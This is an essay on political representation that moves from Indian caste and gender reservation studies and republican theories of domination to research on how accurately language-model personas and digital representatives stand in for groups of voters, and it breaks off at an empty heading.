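Pande's and Jensenius's results disagree less than they seem to, and both can be right. Pande studied what whole states did, while Jensenius compared reserved constituencies with others in the same state. Suppose that Scheduled Caste members persuade a state to raise a job quota from 15 to 16 per cent. A young man from a Scheduled Caste can then apply for the extra jobs whether or not his own constituency is reserved. The policy may help him a good deal, but a comparison of constituencies will show no difference, because both kinds have gained equally.

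It is surprising that a member does so little for her own constituency, since Indian politicians spend most of their time in their constituencies and people believe that they help citizens get things from the state, as Ideas for India's *Caste quotas in politics and development outcomes* observes. One explanation is that individual members of any caste have little influence on local development. But Owens and colleagues cite a study of close elections in which constituencies won by women grew 2.3 percentage points faster than those won by men, which suggests that members can make a difference.

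I think the make-up of the electorate is a better explanation. Scheduled Castes are a minority in every constituency, including the reserved ones, so a member who served only them would lose. Scheduled Tribes are a majority in about half of the constituencies reserved for them. This explanation fits another study summarised by Owens and colleagues, which found that seats reserved for Scheduled Tribes reduced poverty and seats reserved for Scheduled Castes did not.

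Women are in a different position from either group because they are about half the voters in every village. A woman head who builds wells pleases a large part of her electorate and annoys few men, because men drink the water too.

Place does not fully explain the difference in results. Birbhum had a well-run council system with elections since 1978, which may help to explain the strong results there. But Rajasthan had held no regular council elections before 1995, and Chattopadhyay and Duflo still found clear effects in one of its districts, while Dunning and Nilekani found weak ones in the same state. The two studies concerned different groups and goods. A well serves everyone nearby, while a job or a house goes to one family, and a president with one house to give may choose a supporter of her party.

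### One third of Parliament

In September 2023 India's Parliament passed the 106th Amendment to extend reservation for women to the Lok Sabha, its lower house, and the state assemblies. The amendment reserves about a third of the seats for women, including about a third of those already reserved for Scheduled Castes and Tribes. But it takes effect only after a new census and a redrawing of constituencies (delimitation), as Outlook India's *Women's Reservation Bill Explained* (2026) sets out.

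Delimitation is contentious because southern states, where the population has grown more slowly, fear losing influence to the north, a dispute that has little to do with women. A government bill to speed up the process failed in the Lok Sabha on 17 April 2026, with 298 of the 352 votes it needed. A second attempt, the 132nd Amendment Bill, passed the Lok Sabha by 363 to 166 and the upper house by 177 to 65 on 3 December 2026, according to DNA's *After Lok Sabha, Rajya Sabha approves Delimitation Bill* (2026). At least half of the state legislatures must still ratify it before it goes to the President for assent. The government is aiming for the 2029 elections, but this depends on ratification and on finishing the delimitation in time, as Basu (2026) notes in *What the one-third women's reservation means*.

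The new bill would also enlarge the legislatures by half. If the Lok Sabha grew from 543 seats to about 815 and reserved a third of them for women, about 543 would remain open to men, the same number as now. That probably made it easier for the men who hold most of the current seats to vote for the bill.

The village results are an uncertain guide to what the new members would do. A village head works close to the people she serves and has some freedom in spending a small budget. A member of Parliament usually votes as her party tells her, and Pande's argument implies that the member's identity matters less where parties have that much control.

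### The same voters under a different head

None of these studies tested what happens when a group has no vote. Women, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes have voted on equal terms with other Indians since the first general election in 1951–52. A male village head in Birbhum is the actual rather than virtual representative of the village's women, because they could vote for the council that chose him. Pande writes that reservation changes "legislator identity without affecting voter identity". The studies therefore test descriptive representation, and Phillips and Mansbridge could cite them more directly than John Stuart Mill could. To learn what the vote itself does, researchers have to study places where the electorate changed, as Grant Miller did when he examined child deaths after American women gained the vote.

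The Indian evidence may still bear indirectly on excluded groups. Broockman's formula for a legislator's reasons to help someone was βE + I, where βE is the electoral reward and I is the satisfaction of helping. A male head in Birbhum had both reasons to build wells for women, but he built fewer than a woman would have. If women could not vote, he would have only the satisfaction of helping. If both reasons together were too weak to get the wells built, it is hard to see why that one alone would do better.

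This argument rests on several assumptions, the first being that the men's spending amounted to neglect. Women and men heads made different choices, but perhaps the men balanced both sexes' requests fairly and the women favoured their own sex. Chattopadhyay and Duflo offer some evidence against this, having found that spending under women heads was also closer to the average of both sexes' requests. But that average overlaps a good deal with women's priorities, and when the researchers put both into the same calculation, only the link with women's priorities remained, and it was not very strong. So the men probably underspent on water.

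The argument also holds only if the reservation system did not cause the men's neglect. A man in an unreserved council knows that a woman will probably head it within an election or two, so he may leave the wells to her. Chattopadhyay and Duflo warn that men in these councils might have spent differently if India had never reserved any headships. A member of the British Parliament in 1867 had no such reason to leave women's concerns to a successor, since no woman was going to take his place.

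Broockman's experiment suggests that guardians are not kinder to people who cannot vote for them. Legislators answered a man who had no means of rewarding them about half as often as one who did. Opponents of women's suffrage thought that men looked after women partly because women did not compete with them in politics. If they were right, I would be larger for a group without votes and might make up for the missing βE. The evidence from India cannot rule this out, because women had the vote in every village studied.

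If women in Birbhum voted as their husbands told them, male village heads would have had little to fear from women's votes, and women in their villages would already have been close to excluded. The evidence would then bear more directly on excluded women, but it would no longer show that men neglect women even when they need their votes.

Even if all these conditions hold, the argument supports only a claim about the direction of the effect, not its size. The figure of nine water facilities in a district of West Bengal can't be used to estimate how much English or American women lost before they could vote. The argument also applies better to legislators than to husbands. A village head looks after thousands of women, most of whom he hardly knows, whereas James Mill's case for excluding women depended on a man's feelings for his own wife and daughters.

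Jensenius found that Scheduled Castes did as well in constituencies represented by other castes as in their own. This gives some support, at least for local development, to the claim that a group does not need members of its own kind. It does not support the broader case for virtual representation, that a group does not need votes. Suppose that Scheduled Castes are 15 per cent of the voters in an unreserved constituency and that the last election was decided by 5 per cent. A member from another caste could lose his seat by ignoring them, and this may be why they do no worse under him than under one of their own. If they lost their votes, he would lose that reason to help them, and we could not learn from the comparison of constituencies how he would then behave.

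## Whether good protection is enough without a say

A defender of virtual representation could accept all the evidence about ignorant and self-interested guardians and conclude only that excluded groups need better ones. That evidence does not show whether good protection is enough without a say, because a group whose guardian has failed can complain about the failure itself. Testing that premise requires asking whether a group would still have a complaint if its guardian never failed.

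Suppose a council of mill owners governs a town where the mill workers have no vote. The council knows exactly what the workers need and always acts on it. In the inspector model, its error is zero and the weight it gives the workers is 1, so it appoints the ten inspectors they need. It has done equally well on wages, schools and housing for thirty years. If the workers still have a complaint, the sufficiency premise is false.

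For this test, the workers' "interests" must mean everything that is good for them other than having a say. Otherwise, a council that served all their interests would have to give them the vote. John Stuart Mill doubted that anyone could separate having a say from those other interests. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he attacked the old saying that despotism would be the best government if good despots could be guaranteed. He thought that even a despot of superhuman ability would be managing a passive people who had no reason to think about public affairs and would lose the capacity to do so. This objection is serious, but it still concerns what is good for the workers, and a defender of the council could meet some of it by letting them run their own schools and clubs. Arguments about power and rank are harder to meet in that way.

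### The kindly master

The best-known argument about power comes from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton who has revived the Roman republican idea of freedom. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that the Romans illustrated this idea with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave might do as he liked all day, but only with his master's permission.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds up the idea from single choices. Applied to the council, his argument runs as follows.

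1. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.
2. An agent who can interfere more or less at will dominates the choice, even if it never interferes.
3. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches a person's basic liberties, such as where she lives, what she says and how she manages her own affairs.
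4. Power does not dominate people if they suitably control it themselves.
5. The council has power over the workers' basic liberties, and they do not control it. It therefore dominates them, however well it treats them.

Pettit illustrates the second premise with an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets her speak. He says she has latitude but lacks liberty, because she depends on the employer's will. The third premise keeps the theory from ruling out every trivial power. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

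Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who shares many of Pettit's concerns, objects that this makes people worry about mere possibilities. If it is bad that the council could harm the workers in some imaginary world, then almost everyone is in danger from almost everyone else. Pettit replies that Kolodny has confused two kinds of possibility. A gang might one day form and threaten the town, and the workers should worry about that only as far as it is likely. But the council actually exists and already has the power to harm them, and Pettit thinks this gives them a reason for concern that does not shrink as abuse becomes less likely.

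The perfect council isolates that reason because there is no chance of abuse. People who think power matters only because someone may misuse it will have no objection to the council. Pettit's supporters can answer that the council constantly interferes with the workers by taxing them and telling them how to work. It does so for their good, but they cannot stop it.

Pettit's fourth premise, which connects the argument to voting, is that a hindrance does not count against a person's freedom if it is "subject to the agent's own will", as when someone asks a friend to lock away his cigarettes. A constitution could stop the council from keeping workers in the town by force or from treating like cases differently. But within those limits, the council could still choose whatever general laws it liked. Pettit thinks people need elections to control that choice, along with ways to contest decisions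 in the courts, the press and the streets. A bill of rights would therefore reduce the council's domination without ending it.

### Price and Burke on mild masters

Richard Price, a dissenting minister who supported the American colonists, made a similar argument in his pamphlet *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776). He defined civil liberty as a community's power to govern itself by laws of its own making. People might do as they pleased even under a despot, he wrote, but this would be "an indulgence" that they owed to the spirit of the times or "an accidental mildness in the administration". In a sequel, *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* (1777), he said that people under masters were not free "however equitably and kindly they may be treated".

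Yet Price also came close to accepting the perfect council. He wrote in the sequel that if there were men on whose wisdom and goodness people could "absolutely depend", such men "could not possess too much power", and love of liberty itself would lead people to put themselves under their direction. He thought God's government was like this, and that subjection to it was the same as complete freedom. These remarks fit with what he said about kind masters only if he objected to a kind master because the kindness may stop. On that reading, Price objected to insecurity, and he would have much less reason than Pettit to object to a council that could not fail.

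Price also objected on grounds other than insecurity. He asked what could be more humiliating than having to look up, from birth, to "a creature no better than ourselves" as master. He also denied that superior intellect or virtue had ever given anyone a claim to rule. Both objections would still apply to the council, despite its excellent record.

Burke thought that good treatment could make up for exclusion from high office, but that it could not turn subjects into citizens. In his letter to Langrishe, he wrote that people who were subject to a state without being citizens of it were in servitude by definition. Circumstances could make their servitude more or less tolerable, but "the mildness by which absolute masters exercise their dominion, leaves them masters still." Where only nobles could govern, commoners had a "lower and degraded state of citizenship", which he thought might not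 be a bad arrangement if the nobles taxed them lightly and respected their prejudices.

He also objected that the law let ordinary Protestants exercise "an insulting and vexatious superiority" over their Catholic neighbours every day. A Catholic could resent this lower rank even if no Protestant ever took anything from him.

### Being ranked below other people

Modern philosophers have developed the complaint about rank in several ways. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano holds that a society must advance its members' interests equally, and that they must be able to see that it does. But people disagree about what is good for them and what equality requires, and each judges from a limited and biased point of view. A ruler who claims to treat everyone equally is relying on his own judgment, and those who disagree with him have reason to suspect that it favours people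 like him. An equal vote is a form of equal treatment that people can recognise even when they disagree about these questions.

Suppose the workers believe they need twelve inspectors, but the council appoints ten, which is the right number. To the workers, this looks exactly like a council of mill owners saving money. Publishing the accident figures might persuade them, but people who agree on the figures can still disagree about how much safety is worth in lost wages. The workers object that they have to trust the council to treat them as equals.

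Kolodny objects to the relation between superior and inferior itself. Kolodny (2023) argues that a concern to avoid such relations explains much of political thought, including the case for democracy and objections to paternalism and corruption. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) had already denied that democracy is valuable because it gives people what they want or makes them self-governing. On his view, a worker can point to a member of the council who has more influence than she does over rules she must obey. She could not do so if everyone had the same opportunity to influence those rules.

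Kolodny's argument can sound like Pettit's, but the two lead to different conclusions about a kindly husband. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. Suppose he wishes her only good and even regrets his power. Pettit says that Nora remains dominated because the law has not changed. He reads Kolodny as holding that power makes someone inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it. On that reading, Torvald's goodwill could be enough to solve Nora's problem. Kolodny might dispute the reading, but if it is right, his argument makes a weaker case than Pettit's for changing the law.

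The council cannot avoid the objection this way, because governing means using its power. But Kolodny lists conditions under which officials' power does not make them superiors. Officials must rule for impersonal reasons, live under their own laws and answer to the citizens, and citizens must have equal influence over them. Pettit points out that Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary. The perfect council could meet some of the other conditions, but it does not answer to the workers.

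Arguments from equality also create a difficulty for elected government. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives good reasons to prefer representative democracy to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but that voters still give their officials wide discretion between elections. Voting narrows the gap in power between rulers and ruled, but an elected member still has far more power than the people who chose him.

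A third complaint is about insult. Mill wrote that everyone has a right to feel insulted by "being made a nobody", although he thought only a fool would mind if better-educated people had extra votes. Whether an exclusion is insulting depends partly on the reason for it. A law based on the 1889 Appeal's view of women's judgment would officially declare half the adult population unfit. Manchester lacked its own members because it had grown up after Parliament handed out the seats, not because anyone had declared its people unfit. Kolodny treats insult as secondary, which seems right in Manchester's case, since its people could complain about their inferior position without claiming that anyone had meant to insult them.

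The differences between these complaints would be clearer if only the council could vote. The shopkeepers would then be as dominated as the workers. The workers would still rank below the council but no longer below the shopkeepers, and much of the insult would disappear because nobody had singled the workers out.

### The case for judging by results

The American philosophers Richard Arneson and Jason Brennan think that arguments of this kind rest on a mistake about what a vote is. A worker who chooses her own religion runs her own life, but when she votes on factory inspection she helps run other people's lives, including those of children in the mill. Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that nobody has a basic right to power over others, and that anyone who holds it, whether a king or a voter, must justify it by what it does for the people it affects. Mill also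 saw voting as power over others, and he considered such power a trust to which nobody could have a moral right.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan compares voters to a jury. A defendant can object if the jurors ignored the evidence or did not understand it, because they are deciding what happens to him. He thinks citizens can object in the same way to an electorate that decides their future out of ignorance.

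This argument is strongest in the case of the perfect council. Suppose the council appoints ten inspectors, and twenty workers die in the mills each year. If the workers could vote, fear for their jobs would lead them to elect a council that appointed only five, and thirty would die each year. Someone who prefers the elected council has to tell ten more families a year that their relatives died so that nobody in the town would be dominated or outranked, and it would not help much to add that the dead workers had votes.

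Brennan also argues that a vote gives the voter almost no control. In an electorate of 10,001, one vote decides the result only if the other 10,000 split evenly. A voter who thinks her side's support is equally likely to be anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent has about one chance in a thousand of deciding the election. If she instead knows that each of the others has a 45 per cent chance of voting for her side, her chance is far below one in a billion. If she lost her vote, the government would have just as much power over her as before.

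Arneson and Brennan conclude that people should choose a political system much as they choose a tool, by how well it works. Brennan adds that the respect people attach to the vote is a social convention. Countries refuse medical licences to people who have not studied medicine, and nobody thinks this makes them inferior, so people could come to think of voting in the same way. To the worry that a restricted electorate would neglect poor people, he replies that most voters try to support what is good for the country, and that badly informed voters often do not know which policies would help them. His reply comes close to the doctrine of virtual representation, though he relies on studies of voters rather than on common interests, as Burke did.

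### What the workers can answer

The claim that nobody has a right to power over others applies to the council too. The workers need not claim a right to rule anyone. They can say that the council already rules them and that, if someone must have this power, it should not be the owners alone. Arneson can agree that the council has no right to rule and say that it may do so only because the results are best. But the workers can then ask why living under power they cannot check should not count as one of the results. If it counts at all, thirty deaths with a vote are not automatically worse than twenty without one, although ten more deaths weigh heavily against having the vote. To refute the sufficiency premise, the workers' lack of a say does not have to outweigh everything else, but only has to be a loss that good protection does not fully make up for.

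Brennan is right that a single vote almost never matters, but this also weakens the case for exclusion. One worker's ignorance almost never matters either, so taking her vote away does almost nothing to protect anyone. Brennan therefore has to argue from the combined effect of many ignorant voters, and his opponents can likewise argue from the combined effect of excluding many people. Millions of women voting in 1867 would have changed whom candidates had to please, even though one woman voting would not have. Kolodny's complaint is about unequal influence, so it applies however small each person's influence is. A worker whose vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding an election has as much influence as a mill owner voting in the same election.

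Pettit has a harder problem here, because his theory is about control. Kolodny, following the philosopher Thomas Simpson, objects that if the people as a whole control the government, each citizen seems to have exchanged one master for another. Pettit replies that the people are like a team of lifeguards with set plans for a few emergencies. Voters can remove a government by following the rules of an election, but they have no set plan for picking on one citizen. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but they have no way to decide together to attack cyclists. This answer works well for a loosely organised public, but less well where most voters belong to one disciplined party, which can make new plans at any time.

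Neither Arneson nor Brennan needs to believe that perfect councils exist. Arneson defends democracy where it works better than the alternatives. Real guardians are ignorant or indifferent often enough that someone who cared only about results could still want mill workers to vote. Even if good protection is enough without a say, virtual representation might still be a poor way to provide it.

The comparison with medical licences fails because a person without a licence can still refuse a doctor's treatment, while a woman without a vote must obey the law whatever she thinks of it. Judith Shklar, in *American Citizenship* (1991), observed that Americans had fought hard for the vote and then often did not use it, which makes sense if they wanted the standing of a citizen more than influence over policy. Even if that standing is a convention, as Brennan says, people have to live among neighbours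 who follow it.

### A minority that votes and always loses

A permanent minority has an equal vote, which the mill workers lack, yet it may be worse off. Suppose that three tenths of a country's people speak a minority language, and that the majority has outvoted them on every question about schools for fifty years, so their children still cannot read their own language.

Voters can count as equal under Kolodny's formal test of equal influence even when some of them can never decide the result. By Pettit's account, two people have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the result, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. With five voters, each one decides the result when the other four split two against two. That happens in 6 of the 16 possible patterns, so all five have equal influence. But if three of the five always vote together, the other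 two can never decide the result. Kolodny admits that treating every pattern as equally likely is artificial. He also has a more demanding ideal of equal informal influence, though he doubts that it is feasible.

Pettit would ask whether the minority can put its defeats down to bad luck. People who find a new prison next door have no special grievance if a fair process would have put it there without hostility towards them. After fifty years of defeats on the same subject, the language minority has good reason to blame hostility or indifference. Non-domination therefore supports its complaint and requires something beyond the vote, such as a constitutional right to schools or an assembly of its own. Christiano reaches a similar conclusion, because the minority can see that the law does not advance its interests equally.

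Price is less helpful because his statements conflict. In 1776 he identified a community's will with that of its majority, so the minority would count as free. In 1777 he said that a community was enslaved if a part of it governed the whole, as a permanent majority does. The complaint about insult mostly fails, since nobody has declared the minority unfit to vote. This case favors Arneson and Brennan. Most people would probably rather be a mill worker under the perfect council than a member of this minority, which clearly shows that a vote doesn't make up for a lack of protection, but not that protection makes up for the lack of a vote.

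### Resident foreigners

Foreigners who live in a country pay its taxes and obey its laws, usually without a vote in national elections, though New Zealand has let permanent residents vote since 1975. An engineer who goes abroad on a two-year contract has little reason to complain about this. Kolodny thinks that differences in power matter less when they are brief or easy to escape, and the engineer can go home, where he has a vote. The rule doesn't insult him either, because it isn't based on doubts about his judgment.

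Someone who has cleaned offices in the same city for thirty years is in a different position. Her children were born there, and leaving would be very hard for her. If she can become a citizen on reasonable terms, she can gain a say by doing so. But if the state will never accept her, the complaint about rank again applies in full, and the permanent refusal begins to look like a judgment on her.

Non-domination applies to both the engineer and the cleaner, but unequally. Both can usually go to court, write to newspapers and join a march, which gives them some of the means Pettit values for contesting decisions. Neither can help choose the legislature, which may also be able to deport them, and that threat means much more to the cleaner. Christiano's argument depends on an account of who belongs to the society that owes its members equal treatment. Critics of his book pressed him on what kind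 of group democratic principles apply to, as he notes in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). Good treatment seems close to sufficient for the engineer, whatever the theory, but it is hard to say the same of the cleaner.

### Children

The premise that good protection is enough without a say is most plausible for young children. Price said that natural equality belonged to adults who could direct their own conduct. A law that keeps four-year-olds from voting does not insult them, because it rests on a true judgment about them. It also leaves no class of people permanently below another.

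The argument from non-domination still partly applies. In *Just freedom*, an interview in Prospect, Pettit says the Romans used *dominatio* for what a woman, a child or a slave suffered. A small child cannot control her parents' power over her, so the republican remedy must be for other people to control it on her behalf. This reduced form of the argument calls for checks on the guardian even when a vote would be useless.

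Arneson and Brennan can ask why, if incompetence justifies excluding children, it should not justify excluding incompetent adults. Part of the answer is that children's exclusion ends when they grow up. An exam for voters would probably exclude people with little schooling. Their children's schools would then depend on legislators the parents could not vote for, so the children would probably be excluded too. Whoever wrote the exam would also have an interest in who passed it. These points give a reason to accept a rough rule about age and distrust a finer rule about competence, though they do not show that every adult judges better than every child.

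### A group that endorses a guardian it did not elect

Suppose, finally, that the mill workers are happy with the council and freely say so. People have endorsed representatives they did not elect. From 1824, poor Irish Catholics paid a penny a month to Daniel O'Connell's Catholic Association, although no public election had made him their spokesman. They could stop paying whenever they liked. But O'Connell had no legal power over them, whereas the council makes the workers' laws.

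For Pettit, the workers control the council only if it must step down when they change their minds. In that case, their endorsement serves part of the purpose of an election. If the council can carry on regardless, they are like the slave who is fond of his master. Price went further and held that no people could sign away its liberty at all. He wrote that such an agreement would bind at most the individuals who made it, and that later generations could always take their liberty back. The workers' daughters would therefore have to be asked whether they endorse the council, even though they might like it too.

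Endorsement removes most of the insult, since workers who turn down a vote cannot say that the council judged them unfit for one. It may also ease Christiano's worry, as long as the workers agree that the council treats them equally. It does not clearly help with Kolodny's complaint. In Pettit's summary of Kolodny's view, being grateful to a powerful person for using his power kindly is one way of submitting to it. A yearly address of thanks to the mill owners might be evidence of inferiority, but a calm decision to leave factory inspection to people who understand it would be much less troubling, especially if the workers could reverse it.

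Arneson and Brennan have no objection to the arrangement while its results are good. But before treating the workers' endorsement as evidence of good results, they would need to know whether it was sincere, because people who depend on the owners for their wages may praise them out of caution. The obvious way to find out is to hold a secret vote among the workers every few years on whether to keep the council, and to dismiss it if they say no. The workers would then be choosing their guardian, and the council would be their actual representative, even if nobody ever stood against it.

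## How AI systems model groups of people, and how accurately

The mill owners' council was assumed to know exactly what the workers needed. Real guardians have to find out, and the relatives and politicians in earlier studies often got it wrong. Guardians can now also consult large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. A legislator could ask a model how a 60-year-old care worker would feel about a pension bill and get a fluent answer in seconds. An accurate answer would help with the knowledge premise but not the motive premise.

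### Three kinds of stand-in

The cheapest method is persona simulation from demographic labels. A researcher writes a short description, such as a 62-year-old woman in Busan with a high school education, and adds a survey question. The model produces an answer that such a woman might give, without any real woman in Busan taking part. The researcher repeats this with hundreds of descriptions, chosen to match a census or a survey, and adds up the answers as a pollster would. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, trace the method to 2023 work by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave an early model, GPT-3, the backgrounds of real survey respondents and called the results "silicon samples".

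Researchers can also build an agent from one real person's interview or records. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had an AI interviewer talk to 90 Americans about their lives, the minimum wage, and whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones. To predict how one of these people would react to a new proposal, they give a model the person's interview transcript and the proposal, and have it estimate the person's support from 0 to 100, with reasons. The transcript may contain details that a list of labels leaves out, such as a year spent on low wages.

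A digital representative also starts from one person, but it acts in her name, and in some versions she can inspect and correct what it does. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website that works roughly like this:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views, which she can read and edit.
2. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it rates its notes as sufficient. She does not have to be present, or even know about the discussion.
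3. It writes a short opinion on her behalf. It may also propose a joint statement, and it ranks all the statements that agents have proposed.
4. The site picks a winner from the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time.
5. She can rewrite or withdraw anything the agent has submitted, and the site then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows her one recent action to check, which another model has picked out as likely to misrepresent her.

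She can also send the agent to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews her about that topic first.

### Judging a stand-in by the group's decision

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose that a stand-in should lead to the same collective outcome as the person would have produced by taking part. They argue against requiring it to say exactly what the person would have said, because that standard penalizes differences in wording that don't change the group's decision and gives too little weight to small errors that can grow as other people respond to them.

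In their notation, π\* is how the real participants behave, π̃ is how the group behaves once stand-ins have replaced some of them, and τ is the procedure for reaching a decision. V(π, τ) is what the outcome is worth on average to each participant. The stand-ins' error is the largest gap between V(π\*, τ) and V(π̃, τ) across all the procedures and ways of valuing outcomes that the researchers want to cover. If the gap is zero, the participants do as well with the stand-ins as without them.

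Testing more than one procedure matters because the outcome of a majority vote can hide a stand-in's errors. Suppose a committee of nine votes 7 to 2 for a new road, and Ruth is one of the two against. If her stand-in wrongly votes for the road, the count becomes 8 to 1 and the outcome is the same. But if the committee needed unanimity, Ruth's vote alone would have blocked the road, and her stand-in's vote would not. Someone who usually loses could therefore have a very poor stand-in, and the results of ordinary votes would not show it.

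Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of British discussions. In groups of three to five, each participant had written an opinion on a political question. An AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants critiqued it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models on the critiques of 1,828 people, then tested them on 462 others. Given the question, a person's opinion and the draft, the model wrote a critique that the person might have written.

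The revised statements were noticeably worse for the participants when the critiques came from models without such training, but little or no worse when they came from the trained models, even if stand-ins wrote every critique in the group. One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made the same point, while the smaller one just agreed with the draft.

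This is a good result for a limited task. The participants had already written their own opinions, which gave the model plenty of information to work from. Jarrett and colleagues also used another model to estimate the value of each outcome instead of asking the participants, and they say only human endorsement can really settle whether a stand-in is faithful. Yet another language model judged how well the revised statements matched the originals, and its judgments varied little with which stand-in had replaced a single participant. The researchers attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard unusual critiques. They recommend their agents for testing decision procedures, not for replacing people in real decisions.

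### Predicting one person's choices

Before their interviews, the 90 people in the study by Ravi and colleagues voted on two proposals, a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour and a preference for domestic applicants. The model's predictions matched these votes 82 per cent of the time on average. Relatives were less accurate at predicting patients' treatment choices, but the model had an advantage. The interviewer had asked about both subjects, so the model may often have needed only to recognise an opinion that the person had just stated. The figure also means less if the 90 mostly agreed. If four fifths of them opposed a $30 minimum wage, guessing "against" for everyone would be right 80 per cent of the time.

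*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a harder test, in which models predicted how a person would choose between policies they had not yet compared. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between random pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Six models, trained on some of these choices, predicted the rest. Their predictions were more accurate than a rule that assumed left-wing people always preferred Lula's policies and right-wing people always preferred Bolsonaro's, so the models had captured something about individuals beyond party loyalty. When a model filled in the missing answers, a random sample of the volunteers also gave a better estimate of what all of them wanted.

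Qi and colleagues studied far more people, 5,141 Americans who had reported in a national survey how they voted in the 2020 presidential election. They gave two models each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 84.8 per cent of the votes correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, predicted 85.8 per cent. Much of this accuracy presumably came from knowing people's ideology, since most American conservatives vote Republican and most liberals vote Democratic. The models' estimates of the overall Democratic share were also close, off by 3.1 percentage points for Claude and 1.4 for Llama.

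### How a good average can hide a badly represented group

A model can be right about most people and the total while being badly wrong about one group. Suppose 1,000 people have views on a new road, and 200 of them belong to a minority.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Really in favour | 480 (60%) | 90 (45%) | 570 (57%) |
| Opponents the model counts as supporters | 60 | 30 | 90 |
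| Supporters the model counts as opponents | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| In favour, according to the model | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Individual accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The model correctly predicts the views of 85 per cent of people in each group, and its estimate of total support is only three points too high. But it predicts that the minority supports the road by 60 to 40, when the minority actually opposes it by 55 to 45. In the majority, the model mistakes opponents for supporters as often as the reverse, so the errors cancel out. In the minority, every error counts an opponent as a supporter. The minority is too small for this to change the total much, so someone who checks only the total will find almost nothing wrong. Checking the accuracy of individual predictions in each group would also miss the problem, because accuracy does not show the direction of the errors.

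Qi and colleagues found errors of this kind. In the 2020 data, both models overestimated Native American voters' Democratic share by 13 to 14 points, though their estimates for Black voters were within a point of the truth. Only 89 respondents were Native American, so the size of that error is uncertain, but the researchers could rule out zero. The errors for men were more certain. In all three elections studied, from 2012 to 2020, Claude's figures for men were too Republican by 8.5 to 10.6 points. Its figures for women were too Democratic, and its gap between the sexes was about three times the real one.

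Running the model several times and taking the most common answer can correct random mistakes, but it would do little here, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters. Qi and colleagues also tried telling the models not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. This raised Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 points to 25.8. The instruction seems to have made Claude rely more heavily on its associations with the group, which had caused the original error.

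When the researchers removed gender from the profiles, the largest error for either sex fell by 42 per cent for Claude and 22 per cent for Llama, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But when they removed race, the average error across racial groups rose by about 40 per cent for both models, and Claude's figure for Black voters went from nearly right to 18.5 points too Republican. I doubt anyone could have predicted that removing gender would help and removing race would hurt without comparing the results with real votes.

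### People who all sound alike

Researchers who study personas also ask whether simulated members of a group differ from one another as much as real members do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States across 16 identities. They asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, and collected about 100 answers from each group and from each persona. They also asked people outside each group to answer as they imagined a member would.

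Almost every persona gave a narrower range of answers than the real group did. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, GPT-4's 100 answers typically fell into only three. For some groups, the models' answers also resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than its members' own answers. On the question about life in America, this was true of the persona with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons, which covered four models and six measures of similarity, and of the non-binary persona in 16. One answer about immigration from a persona with impaired vision began with regret that it could not visually observe the border. This resemblance to outsiders did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword one more positively.

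Wang and colleagues trace both problems to how companies train these models. Writers rarely state their identity, so a text that mentions blind people may well be by a sighted person. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely words, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. Two remedies helped a little. Giving the persona a name common among Black Americans often brought its answers closer to real ones than the label "Black" did. Raising the setting that controls randomness made GPT-4's answers more varied, but they turned into nonsense before they were as varied as people's.

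The models in that study date from 2023, but *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found much the same narrowness in recent models. It put eight policy questions to 640 Korean personas from an existing collection and compared the answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the personas' answers differed from real people's by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. Every persona preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental leave pay, compared with 61 per cent of real Koreans.

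Where one group in the survey favoured a policy more than another did, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, about as well as chance would do. The researchers also looked at pairs matched by sex, age group, education and region. The original questionnaires asked respondents to pick their first and second choices from a list. Two real people in a matched pair picked the same two options between 4 and 8 per cent of the time, while two personas did so almost half the time.

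With no persona, the model's answers differed from the survey by 41 points on average. Adding four demographic facts cut the gap to 30 points, but adding a full life story as well left it at 31. A life story that a model invents for an imaginary woman may contain no more information about real women than the demographic facts it was based on.

### Simulated meetings

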